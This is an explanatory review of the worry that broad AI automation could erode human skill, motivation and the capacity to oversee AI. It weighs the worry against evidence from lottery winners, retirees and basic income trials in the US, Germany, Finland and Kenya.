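# What life without work shows about human enfeeblement under broad automation

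## What enfeeblement means and who can show whether it happens

Human enfeeblement, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), is the gradual loss of the human knowledge, skill and will needed to run and steer a society, as machines do more of the work. It would not take an attack or a malfunction. People would stop doing things because machines do them better, and after a generation or two they would no longer be able to. The worry is about broad automation, a future in which machines do most of the tasks that people now do for pay and most people have no place as workers. No country has reached that state, so the nearest thing to a test is the large body of research on people who already live without a job or without needing one: the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, recipients of basic income (regular cash payments with no duty to work), and some whole towns and countries.

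### The claim and its versions

The best-known statement of the concern comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell starts from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a single machine meets every human need. People understand it less and less, engineering knowledge decays into ritual, and the machine slowly breaks down with nobody able to mend it. Russell estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived on Earth have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, roughly ten years each, so that civilisation could continue. Each generation had to teach the next because paper can store knowledge but cannot act on it. Machines increasingly can, and once the practical reason to teach disappears, Russell expects the loss of human knowledge to be very hard to reverse, leaving people as "passengers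 in a cruise ship run by machines".

Russell grants that well-designed machines might recognise the value of human competence and decline to do everything. But he thinks "myopic, lazy humans" may overrule them, because learning is subject to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's sensible choice ruins something they all share. Years of hard study look pointless to any one person when a machine already has the skill, and if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. So he thinks the remedy has to be cultural, not technical. He told CNN (2023) that losing "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything" would be another form of catastrophe. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that people learn difficult things mostly because they have to, a psychological claim that researchers can examine long before anyone automates an economy.

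*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how competition could lead to a similar outcome. In its scenario, companies that keep human staff lose out to companies that replace them with AI. Society's problems also grow faster and more complex, and relying on AI even more may be the only workable response. People hand over nearly all intellectual work and eventually physical work too. With little incentive to gain knowledge or skills, they stop understanding how civilisation works and so lose effective control of it. Providing for everyone who is out of work would prevent poverty, but the paper argues that people could still become enfeebled in this way.

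In an earlier paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define enfeeblement in more medical terms, as people becoming physically or mentally weaker through the assistance or interference of AI systems. They propose that societies track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health to detect any widespread decline early. They argue that enfeeblement could also affect others, because people and institutions with impaired judgement might mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations.

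Other writers emphasize delegation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe countless small decisions to let AI navigate, remember or choose, each reasonable on its own. As people's abilities shrink, they depend more on the machine, which shrinks their abilities further, and they may no longer be able to notice when its advice is wrong. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, connects similar deskilling to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that people lose influence bit by bit as AI outcompetes them in one role after another. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) formalizes this spiral. In its model, a society whose human capability has fallen close to zero recovers so slowly that the dependence is effectively permanent, but a rule reserving 20% of tasks for unaided people preserves most of the capability. Both results depend on how fast ability decays in disuse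 and how fast practice restores it, and these rates have to be measured in real people.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks Russell is right that there is a real danger but wrong about what is most at risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any intellectual task.) For Rousse, the deepest loss would be the capacity to care, which he treats as a set of skills kept only through practice rather than a warm feeling. These skills include receptivity, which means letting something strike you as important before you have worked out its use. They also include putting a vague concern into words that others can take up, making commitments without guarantees, and coordinating through requests and promises, including repairing things when a promise fails. A system that drafts the message, ranks the options and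 settles the schedule takes away the occasions to practise these skills. Care in this sense is morally neutral, and Rousse notes that drug cartels also care about their operations.

His argument is philosophical, without data, and is the hardest version to test. A population could pass every memory test and still, by his standard, have lost interest in the world. The nearest existing measures are probably questionnaires about purpose in life and counts of the unpaid work people take on for others.

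### Six links

Taken apart, the fear is a chain of claims about what people do and become:

1. People withdraw from effort. Without the need to earn, they work, study and train less, and put nothing demanding in its place.
2. Their wellbeing and motivation fall, because a job gives them more than money (a shape to the day, for instance, and company).
3. Their cognition declines, so that memory and reasoning get worse than age alone would make them.
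4. Their skills fade, above all the specialised ones that hardly anyone practises outside a job.
5. They take less part in civic life: they vote and volunteer less, leave associations and stop following public affairs.
6. Too few people remain who can understand, check, correct and if need be stop AI systems.

Some of these links matter more to the conclusion than others. Wellbeing could stay high while everything below it on the list declines. Russell and Hendrycks both point to the film *WALL-E*, whose passengers are comfortable, and comfortable people have little reason to change course. So evidence about whether people are happy without work does not settle whether they stay competent. An unhappy person, for example, may still know how to run a water plant.

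Skills can also fade in people who never stop working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in. Oversight also depends on having enough very able people, and an average can't show how many there are. A country with millions of idle citizens and fifty thousand superb engineers might manage quite well, at least as long as the other citizens could tell whose interests the engineers were serving. The chain includes civic participation because citizens need to be able to judge this.

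### What each group loses

A job today combines three things that broad automation could remove: the need for pay, daily activity, and being needed by others. People no longer need pay from a job if they receive an income whether or not they work. They lose the daily activity when they have nowhere to be and no task to do, and they are no longer needed when nobody would be worse off if they did nothing.

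A person can lose the need for pay, the daily activity of work, or the sense in which others need their work without losing all three. A lottery winner who stays on as a bus driver has lost only the need for pay. A retired nurse has lost the daily activity, but the hospital may still call her back in an epidemic. Under broad automation, the hospital would not need her even then.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the closest earlier attempt to learn about AI futures from such groups. It matches each group to a possible future: the unemployed to forced displacement, lottery winners to sudden abundance, citizens of the Gulf states to guaranteed state jobs, and financially dependent spouses to reliance on a single provider. The paper examines how people fare, not whether they could still run things. It leaves out basic income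 experiments on the ground that most participants neither stop working nor stop needing to.

Their review does give good reasons to ask how each group came to be without work. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for reasons such as illness, job loss or the need to care for a relative. Those who chose to retire report better physical and mental health, even after researchers adjust for differences in prior health and income. Chan and colleagues cite a British study in which unemployment did less psychological damage to people whose partners, housemates or regional peers were also out of work. Researchers also need to record age, because memory and health change with age whether or not people retire.

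| Group | Need for pay | Daily activity | Being needed by others | By choice? | Age | Alone or together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | Lose it, if the prize is large | Keep it unless they quit | Keep it unless they quit | Yes | Any adult age | Alone |
| Basic income recipients | Lose part of it, often for a few years only | Mostly keep it | Mostly keep it | Yes | Mostly working age | Mostly alone, sometimes a whole village or town |
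| Unemployed people | Keep the need and lose the pay | Lose it | Lose it at work | No | Working age | Usually alone |
| Retirees by choice | Largely lose it, thanks to a pension | Lose it | Lose it at work, often keep it in the family | Yes | Mostly late fifties and over | With their age group |
| Retirees against their will | Varies with the pension | Lose it | Lose it at work | No | Often earlier | Usually alone |
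| Financially dependent spouses | Lose it while the partner provides | Swap it for housework and care | Keep it at home | Varies | Mostly working age | Alone |
| Towns whose main employer closed | Keep the need and lose the pay | Many lose it | Many lose it | No | All ages | With neighbours, not the whole country |
| Citizens of Gulf oil states | Lose part of it | Mostly keep it, in lighter state jobs | Unclear | Largely yes | All ages | With fellow citizens |
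| Everyone, under broad automation | Lose it, if society shares the proceeds | Lose the paid part | Lose it as workers | Mostly no | All ages, children included | Together |

No group matches the bottom row. Lottery winners come closest to isolating the effect of money, but the jobs, colleagues and expectations around them stay the same. Unemployed people and those who chose to retire have both lost the daily activity of work, but they differ in nearly everything else, including money, choice, age and how others see them. The loss of being needed is the hardest to study alone, because it usually comes with other losses.

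The children in the bottom row have almost no counterpart in these studies, because nearly everyone studied grew up expecting to work and learned accordingly. Studying them can show whether adults lose what they once had. Russell's deeper worry is about people who never acquire it, and only communities that have lived without ordinary work for a generation or more offer much evidence about that.

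All of this is evidence by analogy. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported a US unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026. The rate is an imperfect measure because it counts only people who are looking for work, and it fell that month because people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, but that is well under one percent of the American workforce. Chan and colleagues note a related limit in their evidence, since nearly all their studies come from societies that prize paid work and organise status around it.

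Because of that limit, current studies may exaggerate the harm to wellbeing, since stigma makes joblessness hurt more today than it might if everyone were jobless. They probably understate the harm to competence, because people without work still live among working doctors, electricians and teachers who preserve the knowledge, and schools still train children for jobs. Most of the people in the older studies also had no machine that could do their thinking for them.

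### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

The main difficulty in this research is that people who leave work differ from people who stay. Someone may retire because their memory is failing, so anyone who simply compares retirees with workers will blame retirement for a decline that came first. Following the same people over several years reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a hidden illness can start before retirement and cause decline afterwards.

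In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives the treatment. Chan and colleagues cite one on Job Corps, an American employment programme for young people. Because chance alone determined who got a place, researchers could attribute later differences between the two groups to the programme, apart from those that luck would produce. We can learn only a limited amount about broad automation from trials, because nobody can abolish work in a randomly chosen half of the world's countries, and participants in a small trial still live among neighbours whose jobs are unchanged.

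A natural experiment is an event or rule outside people's control that changes who works. When a firm shuts down completely, all its workers lose their jobs regardless of their health or diligence, and researchers can compare them with similar workers at firms that stayed open. A lottery picks winners by chance, so researchers can compare them with other people who bought tickets.

An instrumental variable is an outside influence on working, such as a pension age, that researchers use to separate the effect of leaving work from the reasons people leave. Suppose that in some country the share of people in retirement jumps from 30% to 50% at the age of 62, when the state pension starts, and that average memory scores drop at the same point by 0.02 standard deviations more than ageing would explain. (The numbers are invented.) If reaching 62 affects memory only through retirement, the whole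 drop must come from the 20% of people whom the pension moved out of work. The effect on them is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the share retired:

0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1 standard deviations.

The result describes only those people. A builder who stopped at 58 with a ruined back would have been retired at 62 under any pension rule, and a surgeon who means to operate until 75 would still be working, so neither affects the estimate. Broad automation would put the surgeon out of work too, but the estimate doesn't show how that would affect her, and her skills may be among those a society most needs to keep.

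The standard deviation (SD) in that example measures how spread out a group's scores are, and researchers use it to compare results from tests with different scales. IQ tests have an SD of 15 points, so a fall of 0.2 SD equals 3 IQ points. It would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 42nd percentile, a change few people would notice in a friend. It could still matter for the supply of overseers. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that some task requires ability at least 2 SD above the current average, which about 2.3% of people have. If the whole population's scores fell by 0.2 SD, that share would drop to about 1.4%, a loss of about two in five. This assumes that the most able people decline as much as everyone else, which readers can't check from a study that publishes only averages.

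Two common measures of wellbeing can give different results for the same person. Evaluative wellbeing is how people judge their lives as a whole, for example when they rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Affective wellbeing is how they feel from moment to moment. A man who lost his job in spring may report feeling calm and cheerful while fishing on a Tuesday afternoon and still rate his life a 4. Chan and colleagues treat a sense of purpose and personal growth as a further dimension, which psychologists call eudaimonic wellbeing. It is closer than the other two to the motivation that Russell fears people could lose and the care that Rousse describes.

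Cognition similarly divides into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is reasoning and memory applied to new material. One test of it is to read out ten unrelated words and ask for them again five minutes later. Crystallised ability is knowledge already in place, such as the meaning of "reluctant". Fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood onwards, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up much longer, so a study's findings about retirement can depend on which kind it measured. Overseeing a complicated system takes both, because the overseer has to know how the system normally behaves and be able to work out faults that nobody has seen before. It also takes practised skill, which neither kind of test measures, so a word-recall score can't show whether a retired grid engineer could still restart a power station.

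## What lottery winners do when they no longer need the pay

Lotteries are a good test of the first link in the chain, withdrawal from effort, because a win reduces the need for pay without changing the winner's health, job or neighbours. The effects of other windfalls are harder to interpret. For example, people often expect an inheritance and plan around it, and it usually follows a death in the family.

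A lottery is a fair experiment only among people who had the same chance of winning. Someone who buys ten tickets a week is more likely to win than someone who buys one, and may also differ in income or attitude to work. The three main studies of winners' earnings deal with this problem in different ways.

### How much less winners earn

The Swedish study *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) has the strongest design. It followed about 200,000 lottery players of working age. Some held savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, some subscribed to a monthly lottery, and some had won a place on a morning television show, where they drew their prize from a stack of scratch cards. The researchers compared players only with others who had the same chance of each prize. One comparison group had 1,509 savers who each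 won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw, so luck alone decided the size of the prize. Most prizes in the study were tiny, but nearly 1,500 were worth a million kronor (about $140,000) or more.

For *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote wrote to people who had played the Massachusetts Megabucks lottery in the mid-1980s and asked for access to their Social Security earnings records. Their main sample has 237 winners of major prizes and 259 players who had won only small sums. The median major prize was $635,000 in 1986 dollars, paid out over 20 years. Only 42% of the winners replied, and winners of larger prizes replied less often, so the sample may not be typical even of lottery winners.

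Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* by using US tax records from 1999 to 2016, which cover 90,731 working-age winners of at least $30,000. The records don't show how many tickets anyone bought, so the researchers compared each year's winners with people who won in later years and whose earnings had followed the same trend until the first group won. These prizes were much smaller than the ones in Massachusetts, with a median of about $44,000 after tax.

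In all three studies, winners earned less for as long as the researchers followed them. In Sweden, yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 kronor for every 100 kronor won, and the effect lasted more than ten years. In the American tax records, households earned $2.30 less per year for every $100 won.

Economists often convert a prize into the yearly income it could provide, and then ask how much less people earn for each extra dollar of that income. They call this the marginal propensity to earn. Imbens and colleagues put it at about 11 cents and Golosov and colleagues at 52 cents. For Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues estimate an average of about 8 cents over a lifetime, counting pay after tax, with a range from 17 cents for people who win at 20 to 4 cents for those who win at 60. (Chan and colleagues give 11%, which matches the average in a 2015 draft by Cesarini and colleagues.)

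### Why the American estimate is larger

An estimate of 52 cents in the dollar means that people work less and give up earnings equal to about half of any new income. At 8 or 11 cents, they would hardly change how much they work. The gap between these estimates matters for the enfeeblement argument, but much of it comes from different calculation methods.

Imbens and colleagues measured prizes before tax, so they included money that winners never got to spend. They also counted only the winner's earnings, which missed any drop in a spouse's earnings. Finally, they assumed an interest rate of 10%, which converts a prize into a much larger yearly income than a lower rate would and so makes the same fall in earnings look smaller by comparison. When Golosov and colleagues made these choices one after another with their own data, their estimate shrank from 52 cents to 13.

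| What the estimate counts | US tax records | Earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings, prize after tax | 52 cents | Sweden: 33 cents |
| Household earnings, prize before tax | 33 cents | |
| Winner's earnings only, prize before tax | 24 cents | |
| The same, at a 10% interest rate | 13 cents | Massachusetts: 11 cents |
| Winner's take-home pay, prize after tax | 41 cents | Sweden: 14 cents |

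Sweden's published figures are so low partly because they count take-home pay. Swedish taxes are high, so a worker who gives up 100 kronor of salary loses far less than that after tax. The first row compares Sweden and the United States on the same basis, and the Swedish response is still about 40% smaller. Golosov and colleagues take this as a real difference between the countries and warn against using one country's estimate to make predictions about another. The same caution applies to using either number to forecast life under broad automation.

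### What a prize buys

Suppose a Swede with average earnings wins two million kronor, about $280,000. For each million, Cesarini and colleagues found that winners worked 1.3 hours less per week and earned about 5.5% less per year. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, then:

2 × 1.3 hours = 2.6 hours less per week

2 × 5.5% = 11% less in yearly earnings

The average working week in the sample was a little over 32 hours, so this winner would still work about 30. Over a Swedish working year of 47 weeks, the difference is about 122 hours, or three full-time weeks. Real winners don't all respond this way. Cesarini and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the fall in earnings to people who stop working altogether, and most of the rest to people who keep working but for fewer hours.

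Three weeks is also close to the time off that some winners report taking. In a Swedish survey by Furåker and Hedenus (2009), as summarised by Chan and colleagues, many winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, while others shortened their hours.

American winners who stayed in paid work changed employers no more often than before, but when they did move, they more often went to firms that paid less. Golosov and colleagues suspect that they were accepting lower pay in return for more pleasant working conditions. Each extra $100,000 won raised the chance of becoming self-employed with an income of $15,000 or less by about half a percentage point, but had no effect on the chance of starting a more profitable business. In Sweden, by contrast, winners' income from self-employment fell.

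American winners saved most of the money for later years, as people do when they plan ahead, and nothing else in these findings looks like collapse either. It is harder to say whether winners replaced the work they gave up with something demanding, because tax and wage records show the drop in paid work but not how people used the time. The records would look the same whether a winner spent three weeks of leave learning Italian or watching television.

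### Who quits and who stays

Most winners keep working. In the American and Swedish surveys that Chan and colleagues review, between 85% and 89% did so, although the average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish survey to $7.2 million in one American survey (in 2026 dollars). Older winners were more likely to retire. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004) found that winners were more likely to stay if work was central to their identity, and people in psychologically rewarding jobs also tended to stay.

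The size of the prize seems to have mattered a great deal as well. In the American study with the $7.2 million average, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If they made up 85% of the group, the average prize of those who quit must have been about

(7.2 − 0.85 × 5.2) ÷ 0.15 = $18.5 million.

A few enormous jackpots could account for much of that. Still, the people who stayed had, on the whole, won far less than those who left, so we can't infer from the 85% what everyone would do with $18 million.

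In the tax records, winners' responses also varied with their income before the win. For each extra $100,000 won, winners from the poorest quarter became about 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, compared with about 2 points for the richest quarter. But the richest quarter gave up more earnings, 67 cents per dollar of new yearly income compared with 31 cents for the poorest, mostly by earning less while staying employed. If high pay is at least a rough guide to scarce skills, the people who have them tend to cut back rather than leave. This is mildly reassuring, since a surgeon who operates four days a week probably keeps their skills.

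### Life satisfaction, happiness and mental health

The second claim in the argument is that wellbeing falls when people no longer need to work. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players years after their draws and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. Large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Much of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from winners being more content with their finances.

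People who no longer need the pay do not appear to become miserable, which counts against the simplest version of the second link. But most Swedish winners still had jobs, so their answers can't show how they would have felt if they had stopped working.

### When the prize really does replace the wage

The larger problem with this evidence is that most winners still needed their pay. In the American tax records, the median prize would provide about $1,900 a year for life and the average prize about $8,000, while the winners had been earning about $34,500 a year. A million kronor is less than six years of the median Swede's disposable income. People who keep their jobs after a win of that size may do so because they love their work or because they can't afford to quit.

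Estimates per dollar won don't solve this problem, because earnings can't fall below zero. A worker on $40,000 a year who wins $4 million and quits has cut her annual earnings by only $1 for every $100 she won. That looks like a weak response, even though she has stopped working completely. Golosov and colleagues found the smallest effects per dollar among winners of more than $1 million, and they give this limit on earnings as the reason.

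Winners whose prizes far exceeded their wages are more useful to look at. Imbens and colleagues studied 43 of them, who received an average of $160,000 a year and had been earning about $17,000. In the year before the win, 70% had some earnings, compared with 49% in the first full year afterwards and 33% by the sixth. Among players who had won only small sums, the share fell from 69% to 57% over the same period, partly because many were reaching retirement age. The big winners' share therefore fell by about 25 percentage points more.

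This group is small, with an average age of 50, and includes only people who answered the survey. The researchers' checks also gave less support to the assumption that chance alone decided who won the very largest prizes. Even so, of the groups in these earnings studies, this one comes closest to people who no longer need pay at all, and its results suggest that far more such people stop working than the surveys imply. Timing may explain part of the difference. Kaplan (1985), one of the older American surveys, recorded what winners did only just after the win, but big winners in Massachusetts were still leaving work three and four years later.

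However, a third of them were still earning something after six years, even though they received about nine times their old pay without working. Some people clearly want to work even when they don't need the pay. But Russell's worry is mainly about learning, and these winners had learned their trades long before they won. Their choices don't show whether a twenty-year-old with the same income would spend ten years training as a surgeon.

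Winners who wanted to keep working also still had jobs to go back to. Golosov and colleagues chose lotteries because a win changes one household's wealth and leaves wages, prices and everyone else's behaviour alone. That makes the estimates credible, but it also means that the winners' employers still needed the work done. Under broad automation, a bus driver who won the lottery could not choose to keep driving, because buses would no longer need drivers. He might put his wish to work into a choir or an allotment, or he might feel the frustration that unemployed people describe. Lottery studies can show that people still want to work after a win, but not what happens to that wish when no one needs the work.

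## What basic income trials changed in work, time use and wellbeing

Tax records show how much less lottery winners earned, but not how they spent the hours they no longer worked. Basic income trials can fill part of that gap, because researchers survey recipients for years and sometimes ask them to keep diaries. The trials assign money by chance, as lotteries do, but recipients tend to be younger and poorer than lottery winners, and many are at an age when people are still training for or choosing a career.

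### Who received what

The first trials tested a negative income tax, a payment to poor households that shrinks as their earnings rise. The United States ran four between 1968 and 1980, and Canada ran a similar one in Manitoba. Recipients worked somewhat less, and wives cut back more than husbands. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes serious flaws in the American experiments. Assignment was not always random, more people dropped out of one group than the other, and participants misreported their incomes. Because the payment shrank as earnings rose, recipients may have worked less either because they had more money or because they gained less from each hour of work.

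In four more recent trials, recipients keep the full payment whatever they earn.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar adults on $50 a month |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 adults aged 21 to 40, living alone on modest incomes | €1,200 a month for three years, tax-free | 1,580 similar adults |
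| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people on the minimum benefit | €560 a month for two years, in place of the benefit | Other people on the same benefit |
| GiveDirectly, rural Kenya, long-term arm | Every adult in 44 villages | About 75 US cents a day for 12 years | 100 villages without payments |

More than two million people applied for the German trial. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people received the money, but the main analyses cover 107.

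### Paid work

Before the American trial began, participants' households had about $29,900 a year on average, so $1,000 a month raised their income by some 40%. Vivalt and colleagues measured the effects with surveys, a phone app and the earnings records that employers file with the state. Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Leaving out the payments themselves, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower, or roughly 5%. The share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. (This figure combines the surveys, which put the gap at 2.2 points, with the employers' records, which put it at 6.6.)

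Most recipients stayed in the labour market. The trial began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work, and employment then rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

In Goethe-Institut's *What the latest experiments really show*, an interview about basic income, the interviewee likens the 1.4 hours to one long coffee break a day. That describes the average well, but probably not what people did. Suppose that an extra 3.9 people in every 100 had no job, and that each would otherwise have worked 40 hours a week. The average would then fall by

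0.039 × 40 = 1.6 hours a week,

which is enough to account for the whole drop. So most recipients probably kept to their usual hours, while about four more in every hundred were without a job at any one time. Low-paid workers often can't choose their hours, and 44% of participants with jobs at the start wanted to work more or less than they did.

This matters for competence because people might lose a skill during a long spell out of work, but not during a short break at work. In this trial, spells out of work were only slightly longer among recipients, averaging about 8.6 months compared with 7.8 months in the comparison group.

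The German recipients started out more secure, since 94% of them were already working. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that they remained just as likely as the comparison group to have a job. A few moved from full-time to part-time work, and average hours fell by about 1.3 a week. Recipients also sent fewer job applications, about one every six months instead of one and a half, and changed employers no more often than the comparison group. A 2026 version of the paper reports the same small shift towards part-time work.

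The German group of 107 people is too small to confirm the apparent contradiction between the German and American results. The margin of error on the German employment estimate is about 5 points either way, so the true effect could be as large as the American one. The two estimates for hours worked are almost identical, although the German one could be due to chance.

Finland's trial tested something different, because the payment replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size. Recipients who stayed out of work were no richer than before, but they no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the €560 if they found one. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that this cut the participation tax rate, the share of a new wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits, by 23 percentage points for full-time work. On a job paying €2,000 a month, that would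 leave the worker €460 a month better off than under the old rules.

Even so, the number of days people worked in the first year barely changed. That could mean that neither the better reward for working nor the end of job-search duties mattered much, or that they cancelled out, with the first drawing some people into work and the second letting others make less effort to find it. Verho and colleagues note that recipients kept using employment services at a high rate after these became voluntary, which is one reason to doubt that many people made less effort.

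In Kenya, the American charity GiveDirectly gives cash to whole villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues reported in 2023 that, about two years in, people there worked as much in total as people elsewhere, but did less work for wages and more in their own businesses. The payment of 75 cents a day is far too little for anyone to stop working, though many poor households could save enough of it to start a small shop. The trial is good evidence that cash need not make people passive, but it doesn't show what people do once they have plenty.

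Many smaller American trials point to a slight rise in employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that used random assignment and have published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 points. Most of these pilots were too small to tell us much individually. For example, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023) describes a trial in Stockton, California, with 131 recipients and a comparison group of 200. If about 60% of people in both groups would normally have a job, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points in either direction, so a real effect of 4 points would be impossible to detect.

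The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for cash payments, goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially among participants in nearly 60% of the programmes. A rise among participants is weak evidence unless it exceeds the rise in a comparison group. In the OpenResearch trial, employment rose by 14 points among recipients and by 15 points in the comparison group.

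### What recipients did with the time

American recipients mostly spent the extra time on leisure. They also spent slightly more time travelling (apart from commuting) and managing their finances. The measurement is unusually good because participants used a phone app to record one weekday and one weekend day each month in 15-minute slots. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

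*Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that German recipients spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends than the comparison group, an increase of about 15%. They may also have slept 10 to 20 minutes more a night, although the lower estimate could be due to chance. Their entertainment time stayed at about 18 hours a week, and their time spent on sport, study or volunteering did not clearly increase. Recipients saved more than a third of the money and gave 7–8% of it to relatives, friends and charities.

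The American trial found little evidence that basic income leads people to retrain, as some supporters hope it will. Recipients were no more likely to complete a degree. Those in their twenties may have studied somewhat more and older recipients less, but neither difference was clear enough to rely on. Economists who forecast the results beforehand were fairly accurate about employment, but they expected enrolment in college courses to rise by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, and in the final year it had risen by 0.2. In Germany, the share of recipients in training or education was about 3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, but this difference could also be due to chance.

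The money seems to have changed people's plans for starting a business more than their actions. American recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to say they had an idea for a business. Few started one, and those who did began small, for instance by printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for their apartment block. The number of new businesses may have been growing by the third year, so a longer trial might have found more. German recipients were no more likely to be self-employed. Of the four trials, only Kenya's showed a clear increase in enterprise.

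Russell assumes that people learn difficult things mostly because they have to. Free time and money alone did not lead many adults to study, roughly as he would expect, but recipients did not turn away from learning either. The trials removed some of the pressure to earn this month's rent, and recipients still had long-term reasons to train because employers kept paying for skills.

The main results of these trials do not directly measure whether recipients became less capable, which would be more useful to know. They include no scores from tests of adults' memory or reasoning, and no check on whether people could still do their old jobs. The closest measure is hourly pay. Among American participants who were working, recipients earned 11 cents an hour less than the comparison group, a difference well within the range of chance. Employers would probably not have noticed a small loss of skill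 within three years, so the pay data rule out only a fairly dramatic decline.

### Wellbeing

The American payments made people feel better for about a year. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large early improvements in stress and psychological distress that had disappeared by the second year. Averaged over the whole trial, any gain in mental health was at most 0.028 SD, far too small for anyone to notice. Physical health did not improve either, in self-reports or blood tests. Life satisfaction and day-to-day mood also rose in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level.

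In Germany the gains were much larger and did not fade. Mental health improved by about 0.31 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 SD. In a March 2026 update, Bohmann and colleagues report that most of the improvement was still there 18 months after the last payment. Only the gain in satisfaction with income had largely worn off. They suggest that recipients had built savings, friendships and better sleeping habits that lasted after the payments ended.

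They also measured sense of purpose by asking people how meaningful they found their lives. Recipients scored 0.25 SD higher than the comparison group after an adjustment for each group's starting score. This result is encouraging but less solid than the others, because slightly more than half of the gap came from a fall in the comparison group's scores, and without the adjustment the evidence for any effect is weak. Those scores may have fallen because some people were disappointed to miss out, although Bohmann and colleagues argue that disappointment does not explain their results.

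Finland's trial produced positive but weak evidence on wellbeing. Near the end of the trial, Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, surveyed participants by telephone and found that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than the comparison group. Only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, so respondents in the two groups may have differed before the payments began. In Kenya, recipients were somewhat less likely than other villagers to report hunger or depression during the pandemic.

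None of the four trials suggests that people become unhappy when they need their pay less. Recipients in the American trial came to value work more and to disapprove more of people who did not work. Employers' records show a larger fall in work than the surveys do. One possible reason, according to Vivalt and colleagues, is that this attitude led some recipients to overstate their employment in the surveys.

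### Why the results differ

The trials' results differ more on wellbeing than on work. The size of the payment may be one reason. American recipients lived in households of three on average, so if they shared the money equally, each person had about $333 a month. Each German recipient had €1,200 to themselves, which raised their monthly income by between 46% and 110%. Bohmann and colleagues think individual control over the money allowed recipients to change their lives.

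Payment size helps explain some of the differences between American trials. Vivalt and colleagues review two programmes that paid $400 a month or less, one for nine months and one for six years, and neither had a measurable effect on employment. A programme in Compton, California, paid more, about $450 a month for two years, and led to a moderate fall in other income. But larger payments do not always lead people to work less, since the German trial paid the most and employment did not fall the most there.

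The participants also started in different circumstances. The Americans had little or no wealth, and more than a fifth were single mothers. They also lacked the health insurance and other protections that nearly all Germans have, so they may have spent on rent and medical bills what Germans could spend on travel or friends. But extra money usually matters most to people who have least, so one would expect the larger gain in America. German recipients may also have felt better partly because they kept their jobs, and with them the company and routine of work. Each explanation is plausible, but the groups differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which is right.

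The trials are also hard to compare because they treated recipients' other benefits differently. The Finnish payment replaced a benefit, so it added nothing to the income of people who stayed unemployed. The German researchers excluded people on long-term unemployment benefit, who would have lost most of the payment to benefit cuts. In Illinois, a special law protected most of the recipients' benefits, while Texas protected fewer. Trials that pay the same monthly amount can therefore raise people's incomes by very different amounts.

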